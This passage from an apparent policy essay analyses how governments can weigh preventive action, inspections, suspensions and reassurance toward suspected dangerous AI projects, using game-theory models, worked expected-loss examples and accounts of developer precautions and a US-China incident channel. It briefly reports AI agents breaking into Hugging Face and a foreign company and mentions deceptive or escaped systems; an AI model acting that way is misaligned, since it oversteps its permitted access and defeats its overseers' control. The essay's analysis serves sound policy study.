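Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro's 2014 article *Known Unknowns*, which Jelnov and colleagues summarise, reaches a related result. If a strong state has excellent intelligence and can wage a preventive war, a weak state won't start a weapons programme, because it expects the strong state to notice and attack. If the intelligence is poorer, the strong state may attack a country that has no weapons and isn't developing any. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States invaded Iraq because Iraq couldn't credibly promise never to seek nuclear weapons, and the United States couldn't establish that Iraq wasn't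 seeking them.

A suspect may also refuse inspection for strategic reasons. In *Confronting an Enemy with Unknown Preferences*, Jelnov, Tauman and Zeckhauser (2018) argue that a state without a bomb may refuse inspectors to deter an attack, or to provoke one that would win it support at home and abroad.

Baliga and Sjöström (2008), in *Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation*, find that ambiguity about whether a state is armed can sometimes make both sides safer. In their model, some leaders of a big power would attack a small power only if they knew it was unarmed. Perfectly accurate inspections would expose an unarmed state to those leaders, giving it a strong reason to arm. Under some conditions, a tough demand for inspections therefore makes the small power more likely to arm. If it can keep the big power guessing, it may not need the weapons, though the big power will sometimes guess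 wrong and attack.

Ambiguity attracts attack in the 2017 model because the enemy wants to destroy a bomb, but deters it in the 2008 model because the opportunist wants an easy victim. A state that follows MAIM resembles the enemy in the 2017 model, because it attacks projects that look advanced. A small country that hinted at a secret superintelligence project, hoping to frighten its neighbours as Saddam Hussein did, might attract sabotage instead. But if its neighbours were looking for a country too weak to defend itself, it would have a reason to keep its real capabilities vague.

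### Models of the race to AGI

Recent papers apply similar methods to AI. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players in a prisoner's dilemma. Mutual cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but the main equilibrium is mutual sabotage. Root then adds AI-related "wonder weapons", repeated play and the possibility of preemptive strikes, and each makes the situation less stable. When the model includes the accumulating risks of misuse, misalignment and proliferation, the two states may have reason to cooperate.

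In *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) also find that shared danger can help rivals cooperate. In their model, two countries choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. Both tend to speed up if the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If the risk is larger, cooperation becomes more stable, although they may still race. The model assumes that exactly one of them will develop AGI and that both see the same risks.

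*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* reaches the opposite conclusion about a race already under way. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose the first state to deploy AGI gains 200 units if the system is safe, but there is a 30% chance that the system causes a catastrophe in which every state loses 1,000. Deploying first has an expected value of 140 − 300, or −160. If a state waits and its rival deploys an equally risky system, the waiting state's expected value is −300, so it does better to deploy. The expected loss from catastrophe is the same in both cases, so deploying first would still be better by 140 if each state's loss were 10,000.

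The paper uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which states race despite an expected loss, and finds that this region grows as the catastrophe gets worse. It also predicts that smaller disasters won't slow the race, because the winner would still take nearly everything.

The cancellation holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. In the invented example, a state should wait if it thinks its rival is less than 53% likely to go ahead. With the catastrophe at 10,000, that threshold rises to 95%. A worse catastrophe therefore encourages restraint as long as each state has some doubt that the other will race. This explains much of the disagreement with Abraham and colleagues, since the countries they consider can still choose whether to start racing.

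The paper proposes two remedies. The first is to make whoever deploys liable for the harm to both players, which would remove the incentive in the example by adding an expected cost of 600. Nobody could collect damages after an extinction, but the paper argues that the prospect of liability could still deter a reckless deployment. The second is to share the winner's prize, which would make players less afraid of coming second.

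Fatalism can distort a decision to strike in the same way. In the illustrative example, a 2% risk of war means the break-even probability cannot fall below 4%. Leaders who are convinced that their rival will start the war anyway put the added risk at zero, which removes this minimum. If both sides expect the other to start a war, each is more willing to strike, and the belief can become self-fulfilling.

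All these models have a fixed list of players. Dam (2026), in *First Attack, Final Offensive*, asks what happens when nobody can be sure the list is complete. The paper starts from the "Dark Forest" argument, popularised by a Chinese science fiction novel, that a civilisation which detects another should strike at once. Dam supposes that one actor, which wants only to survive, has found another and can strike it, collaborate with it or do neither. Actors the first hasn't noticed might attack the first, help it or strike the second, and their choice might depend on what the first does.

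In one example, the known neighbour is certain to keep attacking. Over three time steps, an actor that strikes survives for 2.63 steps on average, compared with 1.91 if it does nothing. The actor can be sure that striking is still the better choice, regardless of its other beliefs about the unseen actors, only if it puts the chance that one of them acts at 44.5% or less. Over two hundred further steps, that limit falls to 3.9%.

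The limits are low because Dam allows for the least favourable belief, that unseen actors would punish a strike and reward restraint. A state might instead have good reason to think nobody else would respond. Similar limits apply to collaborating and to doing nothing when the actor assumes nothing about unseen actors, so the result isn't an argument for peace.

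## Gathering evidence and choosing responses that can be undone

In most of those models, a leader can only strike or hold back. Real governments can usually gather more information first, which is often better than either option in the illustrative example. Suppose a project is 5% likely to be dangerous. The expected loss is 50 units from waiting and 75 from acting at once. If the government sends inspectors first and acts only when they raise an alarm, the expected loss is 34.5 units.

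| Project and verdict | Chance | Loss | Chance × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous, flagged | 4.5% | 550 on average | 24.75 |
| Dangerous, cleared | 0.5% | 1,000 | 5 |
| Harmless, flagged | 9.5% | 50 | 4.75 |
| Harmless, cleared | 85.5% | 0 | 0 |

The value of information is how much a government's expected loss falls if it gathers more evidence before deciding. Without inspectors, the best choice is to wait, with an expected loss of 50 units. Inspection lowers that to 34.5, so it is worth 15.5 units, and the government shouldn't pay more than that for it. Even perfectly accurate inspectors would lower the expected loss only to 27.5 units, because acting against a dangerous project fails half the time.

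Evidence about whether acting would work can also be valuable. Suppose officials think the chance of success is equally likely to be 10% or 90%, and their engineers can do a study to find out which. If the project is 10% likely to be dangerous, the study is worth 20 units, because officials would act only if the chance of success were 90%. If the project is 5% likely to be dangerous, the study is worth nothing, because even a 90% chance of success wouldn't justify acting.

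### When to inspect and when to act

Doctors face the same choice when they can test a patient before treating them. Pauker and Kassirer compared treatment with no treatment in a 1975 article, then added the option of testing in a 1980 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. They found two thresholds for the probability of disease. Below the lower threshold, the doctor should neither test nor treat. Above the higher one, the doctor should treat without testing. Between them, the doctor should test and follow the result.

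Inspection is useful when the probability of danger is between 1.2% and 50%. Both limits follow from Bayes' rule. An alarm from the inspectors multiplies the odds of danger by 9, which raises a probability of 1.2% to 10%, the break-even point for acting. Below 1.2%, even an alarm wouldn't justify acting, so there is no point in sending inspectors. A clean report divides the odds by 9, which lowers a probability of 50% to 10%. Above 50%, the government would act whatever the inspectors reported. If the inspection costs 1 unit, the range is slightly narrower, from 1.5% to 49%.

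The 50% threshold is for acting without an inspection. After the inspectors report, the government should still act if its new estimate is above 10%. If acting carries a 2% risk of a war as bad as the catastrophe, a mistaken strike does more harm, so inspecting first is worthwhile up to an estimate of 59%.

These figures assume that the project stays just as easy to stop while the inspectors work. The next table shows what happens if it becomes harder, starting from a 50% chance that acting now would work.

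| Chance that acting works after the inspection | Ignore the project below | Act without inspecting above |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.2% | 50% |
| 40% | 1.6% | 25% |
| 30% | 2.2% | 17% |
| 20% | 3.6% | 13% |
| 10% | Inspection is never the best choice | |

At a 5% chance of danger, a delay that cuts e to 40% raises the expected loss from inspecting first to 39 units, which is still better than waiting. At a 30% chance, the same delay makes inspecting first slightly worse than acting at once, with an expected loss of 209 units compared with 200. A government that already strongly suspects a project learns less from inspecting it and can expect to lose more from the delay.

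The way the government gathers evidence affects what a project's owner can do during the delay. A request to visit a site warns the owner, who can copy the model's files before the inspectors arrive, while a satellite photograph gives no warning. Inspection is also pointless where inspectors can't tell dangerous projects from harmless ones. In the earlier example of safety laboratories, which keep deceptive models on site, an alarm raised the estimated probability that a project was dangerous from 5% to only 5.6%. The government wouldn't act on either result, so it would be paying for an inspection that couldn't change its decision.

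### Limits and suspensions

A government can sometimes avoid the delay by freezing the project while inspectors work. If a freeze keeps e at 50% when it would otherwise fall to 40%, the freeze is worth 4.5 units at a 5% chance of danger and 18 units at a 20% chance. A freeze whose drawbacks total 3 units would be worthwhile in both cases. The government needs either legal authority over the project or the owner's consent.

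A suspension should end on a set date unless officials produce new evidence. Otherwise they may leave it in place because nobody wants to be blamed for lifting it. The Commerce Department lifted its controls on Claude Fable 5 after 18 days, and the model returned, but some customers probably made other arrangements in the meantime. A small project might lose its engineers in a few months, and a suspension can't be undone if the project doesn't survive it.

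Another mild response is a limit that the owner can lift by meeting a condition. A government might cap the size of a company's training runs until the company installs a power meter that inspectors can read. Suppose the owner of a harmless project would lose 20 units under the cap and 2 by installing the meter. That owner will install the meter, while someone planning a forbidden training run may prefer the cap, so the choice gives the government evidence about the project. The condition must be one that a harmless owner can meet, unlike the demand that Iraq prove it had no weapons.

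With the thresholds worked out so far, a government could respond in steps. A rule requiring developers to report dangerous test results is justified at a 1% chance of danger and inspections at about 1.2%, while a strike that risks war requires 14%. Officials should need new evidence for each step. If they move to a harsher measure merely because the milder one was inconclusive, they will reach a strike with the same estimate of danger they started with.

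Each step also gives the owner time. An owner who intends to build a dangerous system can agree to talks and argue about the inspectors' access while continuing to train the model. A deadline helps, provided the government has decided in advance what it will do when the deadline passes.

### What developers have done as a precaution

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not concluded that the model was dangerous enough to require them. The safeguards include filters against help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and extra security against theft of the model's weights. Anthropic's tests had ruled out the need for these safeguards in earlier models but could not do so for Opus 4, so the company applied them while it continued studying the question.

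OpenAI took a similar step that July with ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks. It treated the system as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which triggers extra safeguards, although it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI first gave a model a precautionary High rating for cyberattacks in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026).

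If these companies were wrong, some users had harmless questions refused and the companies paid for needless filters. Both companies could loosen the safeguards later, as Anthropic did with the biology filters on Fable 5. If they were right and had done nothing, a terrorist might have received help that nobody could take back. Precaution is easy to justify when one error is so much worse than the other. But the companies were judging their own products. Most of these safeguards also protect against dangerous users, and would do much less to stop a system that escaped its developer's control.

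A precautionary rating can also become a habit. If a company rates every new model High because it can't rule out the danger, the rating no longer separates dangerous models from others, and the company has less reason to run the tests that would tell them apart.

The training pauses of 2026 are a more expensive precaution. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, the company stopped some of its training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). In September, after more incidents, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. The Associated Press reported that the company would resume training only when it was confident in additional safeguards. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's riskier training.

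The main drawback of a pause is lost time. If the length of task that AI agents can complete doubles every four months, a developer that pauses for two weeks ends up with agents that can handle tasks about 8% shorter than they otherwise would. After six months, the tasks would be about 65% shorter. A competitor that keeps working gains that much of a lead, so a company can accept a short pause alone far more easily than a long one. OpenAI's August pause also covered only part of its work, and the company began releasing its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

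These developers already had records of what their agents had done, and they could resume whenever they chose. A foreign government that wanted the same pause would have had neither advantage.

### How a suspected state can reassure its rivals

The owner of a suspicious project can also reduce the chance of a false alarm. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider what the United States could do if other countries feared that AI would give it a decisive strategic advantage. They are unsure that such an advantage is possible, but a rival might attack merely because it expects one. They define restraint as a decision not to threaten the survival of other countries, even if American AI made doing so easy.

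It is hard for a government to make rivals believe a promise of restraint with AI. States often try to do this by ensuring that they would suffer for breaking their word, which political scientists call tying hands. An American president might publicly promise never to use AI against another country's sovereignty, so that breaking the promise would damage America's reputation. Suppose an aggressive government would gain 500 units by dominating its rivals and lose 50 by breaking its word. It would make the promise, wait until it had the advantage and then break it. A restrained government would make the same promise, so a rival would learn almost nothing from it.

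A country would have to lose more than it gained by breaking the promise, and Patell and Guest doubt that ordinary damage to its reputation would be enough. American voters might not punish a leader for breaking a promise to an adversary if the country seemed to benefit. Other states usually punish a broken promise in later dealings, but they may have little chance to do so against a country that dominates them. Leaders and their aims also change. A rival might believe that today's president is sincere and still worry about the next one, or about how overwhelming power would change the current one.

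Patell and Guest therefore look for measures that would make domination difficult or impossible, which they call foreclosure guarantees. They think the United States could begin some steps now, such as writing respect for other countries' sovereignty into the specifications that guide how AI models behave, and changing who may use the most powerful systems and how. Other ideas depend on technology that doesn't exist yet.

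They are more hopeful if the rival is unsure, as it probably would be. Suppose Chinese officials think there is a 50% chance that AI can give anyone a decisive advantage, a 40% chance that the United States will get it if so, and a 60% chance that it would then use the advantage to destroy China's government. The product is 12%, which is above the 10% threshold in the illustrative example. If American restraint lowers only the last figure, from 60% to 40%, the product falls to 8% and the officials should wait. The promise might also need to hold for only a few years if China expects to catch up.

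The American government's promises matter even though private companies build most American AI. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers treated AlphaGo, the Go-playing program from Google's DeepMind, as a sign of American state power. Some people object that reassurance is a concession to adversaries. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would be doing it to avoid a war. It sometimes gave up the ability to fight a nuclear war more effectively during the Cold War for the same reason.

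A government can ease others' fear of domination by promising never to use its AI system against them. That does little to ease the fear that the system is misaligned, because the government can't promise that the system will obey. To address that fear, the government has to let outsiders inspect the system.

Suppose 60% of harmless projects would invite inspectors in and only 10% of dangerous ones would. An invitation then divides the odds of danger by 6, lowering a 5% estimate to 0.9%, below the level at which inspecting is worthwhile. But if officials never inspected projects that invited them, owners of dangerous projects would start sending invitations too. To deter this, officials have to accept some invitations, chosen at random.

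In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI development. He would pair the promise with more transparency, better intelligence and heavy investment, so that neither side fell far behind. He admits that promises would not be enough, because the two countries trust each other too little. His argument relies on superintelligence arriving in many small, uneven steps, which would give each side time to check on the other. If it arrived suddenly, both sides would find the promise hardest to keep at the most important time.

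### The incident channel between Washington and Beijing

On 25 September 2026, after President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue with China on the risks and benefits of AI and "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. China confirmed both the next day. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) presents both statements. They differ mainly in what they call the technology, because President Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and the Chinese text keeps the usual term. The US and China had already held a first discussion of AI during trade talks that month, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

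Such a channel could prevent false alarms in which an accident looks like an attack. In the earlier example of a runaway test, a developer's agents broke into a foreign company, and the victim's government had good reason to suspect a deliberate attack. With a working channel, the developer's government could explain within hours. However, a guilty state might send the same message. If governments would report an accident after 95% of real accidents and claim one after 50% of deliberate attacks, the message would roughly double the odds that the break-in was an accident. Test records that the victim could compare with its own would be much stronger evidence.

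The channel has made little visible progress. In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). He also expected the dialogue to cover ways of testing advanced models before release. Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised more cooperation on AI, but The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* found no major breakthrough. Trump said that minimal safeguards would be a good thing, and when asked what they would be, he said that he and Xi had not discussed definitions (iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*). As of early December, there seemed to be no public report of anyone using the channel.

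The American and Chinese governments may not know enough to use an AI safety channel between them. Lee and Hedlin point out in *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to tell the government about safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. Some states have such laws, but bills in Congress have stalled. The US government's main AI testing centre has a budget of $15 million a year, while its British counterpart has almost $90 million. China's government has more power over its companies, but it divides AI oversight among several ministries and agencies and has no specialised centre. Officials in either country could therefore learn about an incident from the newspapers, at the same time as the other side.

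The two governments must also agree on what to report. In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) wrote eight criteria for deciding whether an AI incident needs an international response and tried them on ten cases. They assigned five cases to international coordination and two to a milder alert, and discarded three, including an alleged plot to use the poison ricin and a case of AI in military targeting. They excluded the military case because existing rules leave out military uses. A channel meant to prevent war would have to cover such cases.

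Gomez and her co-authors also found that existing laws tend to wait for proof of harm. Under SB 53, a California law on advanced AI, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. A developer can see that someone has taken the weights but usually can't see what the thief does next. Health officials solved a similar problem by agreeing that governments must report even a single case of smallpox. Gomez and her co-authors propose the same rule for stolen weights, help with weapons of mass destruction and a developer's loss of control over its system. By the time officials could prove harm, it might be too late to act.

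Reporting more incidents would bring more false alarms, but a mistaken message does little harm. The larger danger is that nobody answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call with China's defence minister and Beijing declined.

### Making officials answer for both errors

Officials deciding whether to act respond to the blame they expect for each kind of error. In the illustrative example, a missed threat does nine times as much net harm as a false alarm, so they should act when the probability of a threat exceeds 10%. They would do so if they expected blame in the same proportion. If they expected equal blame for both errors, they would wait until the probability exceeded 50%. If they expected 99 times as much blame for a missed threat, they would act on a 1% suspicion, as the one percent doctrine recommends.

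Stern and Wiener want an expert office in the White House to review proposed security measures, with similar offices in other governments or at the UN Security Council. They modelled it on the White House review of health and environmental rules, which can send a proposal back for improvement or reject it. The reviewers would weigh the risks on both sides and ask how an adversary would respond, a question that matters less in regulating chemicals.

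A reviewer who can only object to proposals can prevent false alarms but not missed threats. The US Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs partly addressed this problem in 2001, when it began writing to agencies to suggest measures they had neglected, such as trans fat labels. A security office could similarly ask why nobody had inspected a suspicious site.

In their 2004 article *The Preventive Use of Force*, the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a system to address both false alarms and missed threats. They think preventive force can be legitimate, but only under rules that hold states accountable before and after they use it. A state that wanted to act would first have to present its evidence to other states. Afterwards, impartial investigators would examine whether the evidence was sound. States that had opposed the action would also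 have to answer for their position if the danger proved real. Buchanan and Keohane considered reforming the Security Council and creating a coalition of democracies that could make the decision if the council failed to.

Under such a system, the American government would have known in 2002 that investigators would search Iraq and publish a verdict, with consequences for anyone who had exaggerated. But it already expected a search and invaded anyway, perhaps because it was convinced that Iraq had the weapons. Accountability of this kind is better at deterring governments from bluffing than at preventing sincere mistakes.

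The reviewers would also have to judge decisions by the evidence available at the time. In the example with a 5% base rate, a government is right to act on every alarm, even though two out of three alarms involve harmless projects. If reviewers punished it for each false alarm without punishing missed threats nine times as severely, it would soon stop acting on good evidence. No reviewers would survive the worst missed threat, extinction, so officials would have to answer the reviewers' questions before making the decision.

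### Reducing the damage in advance

A country may also be able to use resources now to lower L, the loss from a catastrophe, without attacking anyone. Halving L in the example cuts the expected loss from waiting at a 5% suspicion from 50 units to 25. It also raises the break-even probability from 10% to 20%, so fewer suspicions would justify acting, and it lowers the value of an inspection from 15.5 units to about 4.

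Frelinger and Mueller's "Rideout" strategy for the race for AGI draws on the developments that made the Cold War nuclear rivalry more stable. They want the United States to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to keep as many options open as possible. Mazarr wants resilience throughout society, including better protection for critical infrastructure, stronger cybersecurity and plans for working through disruption.

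Some of these preparations are useful whoever causes the trouble. A hospital that can run for a week without its network is better prepared for both a criminal attack and a misaligned AI, and a rival has little reason to fear such a hospital. But Mazarr also wants the United States to hide, disperse and defend parts of its AI industry. A rival would find these sites more suspicious and harder to destroy, as it would any fortified project.

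Resilience also works better against some losses than others. It can greatly reduce the damage from a week-long blackout, and perhaps from a period of domination if the country can hold out until it catches up. Stockpiles and backup generators might hardly lower L against a superintelligence that wanted to kill everyone.

### Spying and refusal

Owners often suspect inspectors of spying, sometimes correctly. In January 1999, American officials told reporters that their spies had used the UN's weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. UN inspectors did not return to Iraq until late 2002. An AI company has even more to lose, because an inspector who copied a model's weights would have the whole product.

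The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, lets a member demand a short-notice inspection of another member's site but allows the owner to cover equipment unrelated to chemical weapons. Inspectors of AI projects could similarly read a power meter or check chip records without seeing the model, although they would learn less about what it can do. The convention's rule hasn't solved the political problem, because no government demanded a short-notice inspection in its first 25 years.

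Powerful states may refuse outside review altogether. Each permanent member of the Security Council can veto a finding against itself. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed there that people must take part in military decisions that use AI, but none of the written statements from the talks include the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

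Rivals have accepted intrusive inspections before, when the inspections applied to both sides. Under a 1987 treaty banning a class of missiles, American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, and Soviet inspectors lived beside one in Utah. But both governments had already decided to give up those missiles, and today's rivals have not decided to give up advanced AI. A government still needs no one else's permission to set up an office that reviews its own decisions, and it could publish the office's standard of evidence so that a rival with a harmless project would know what to show.
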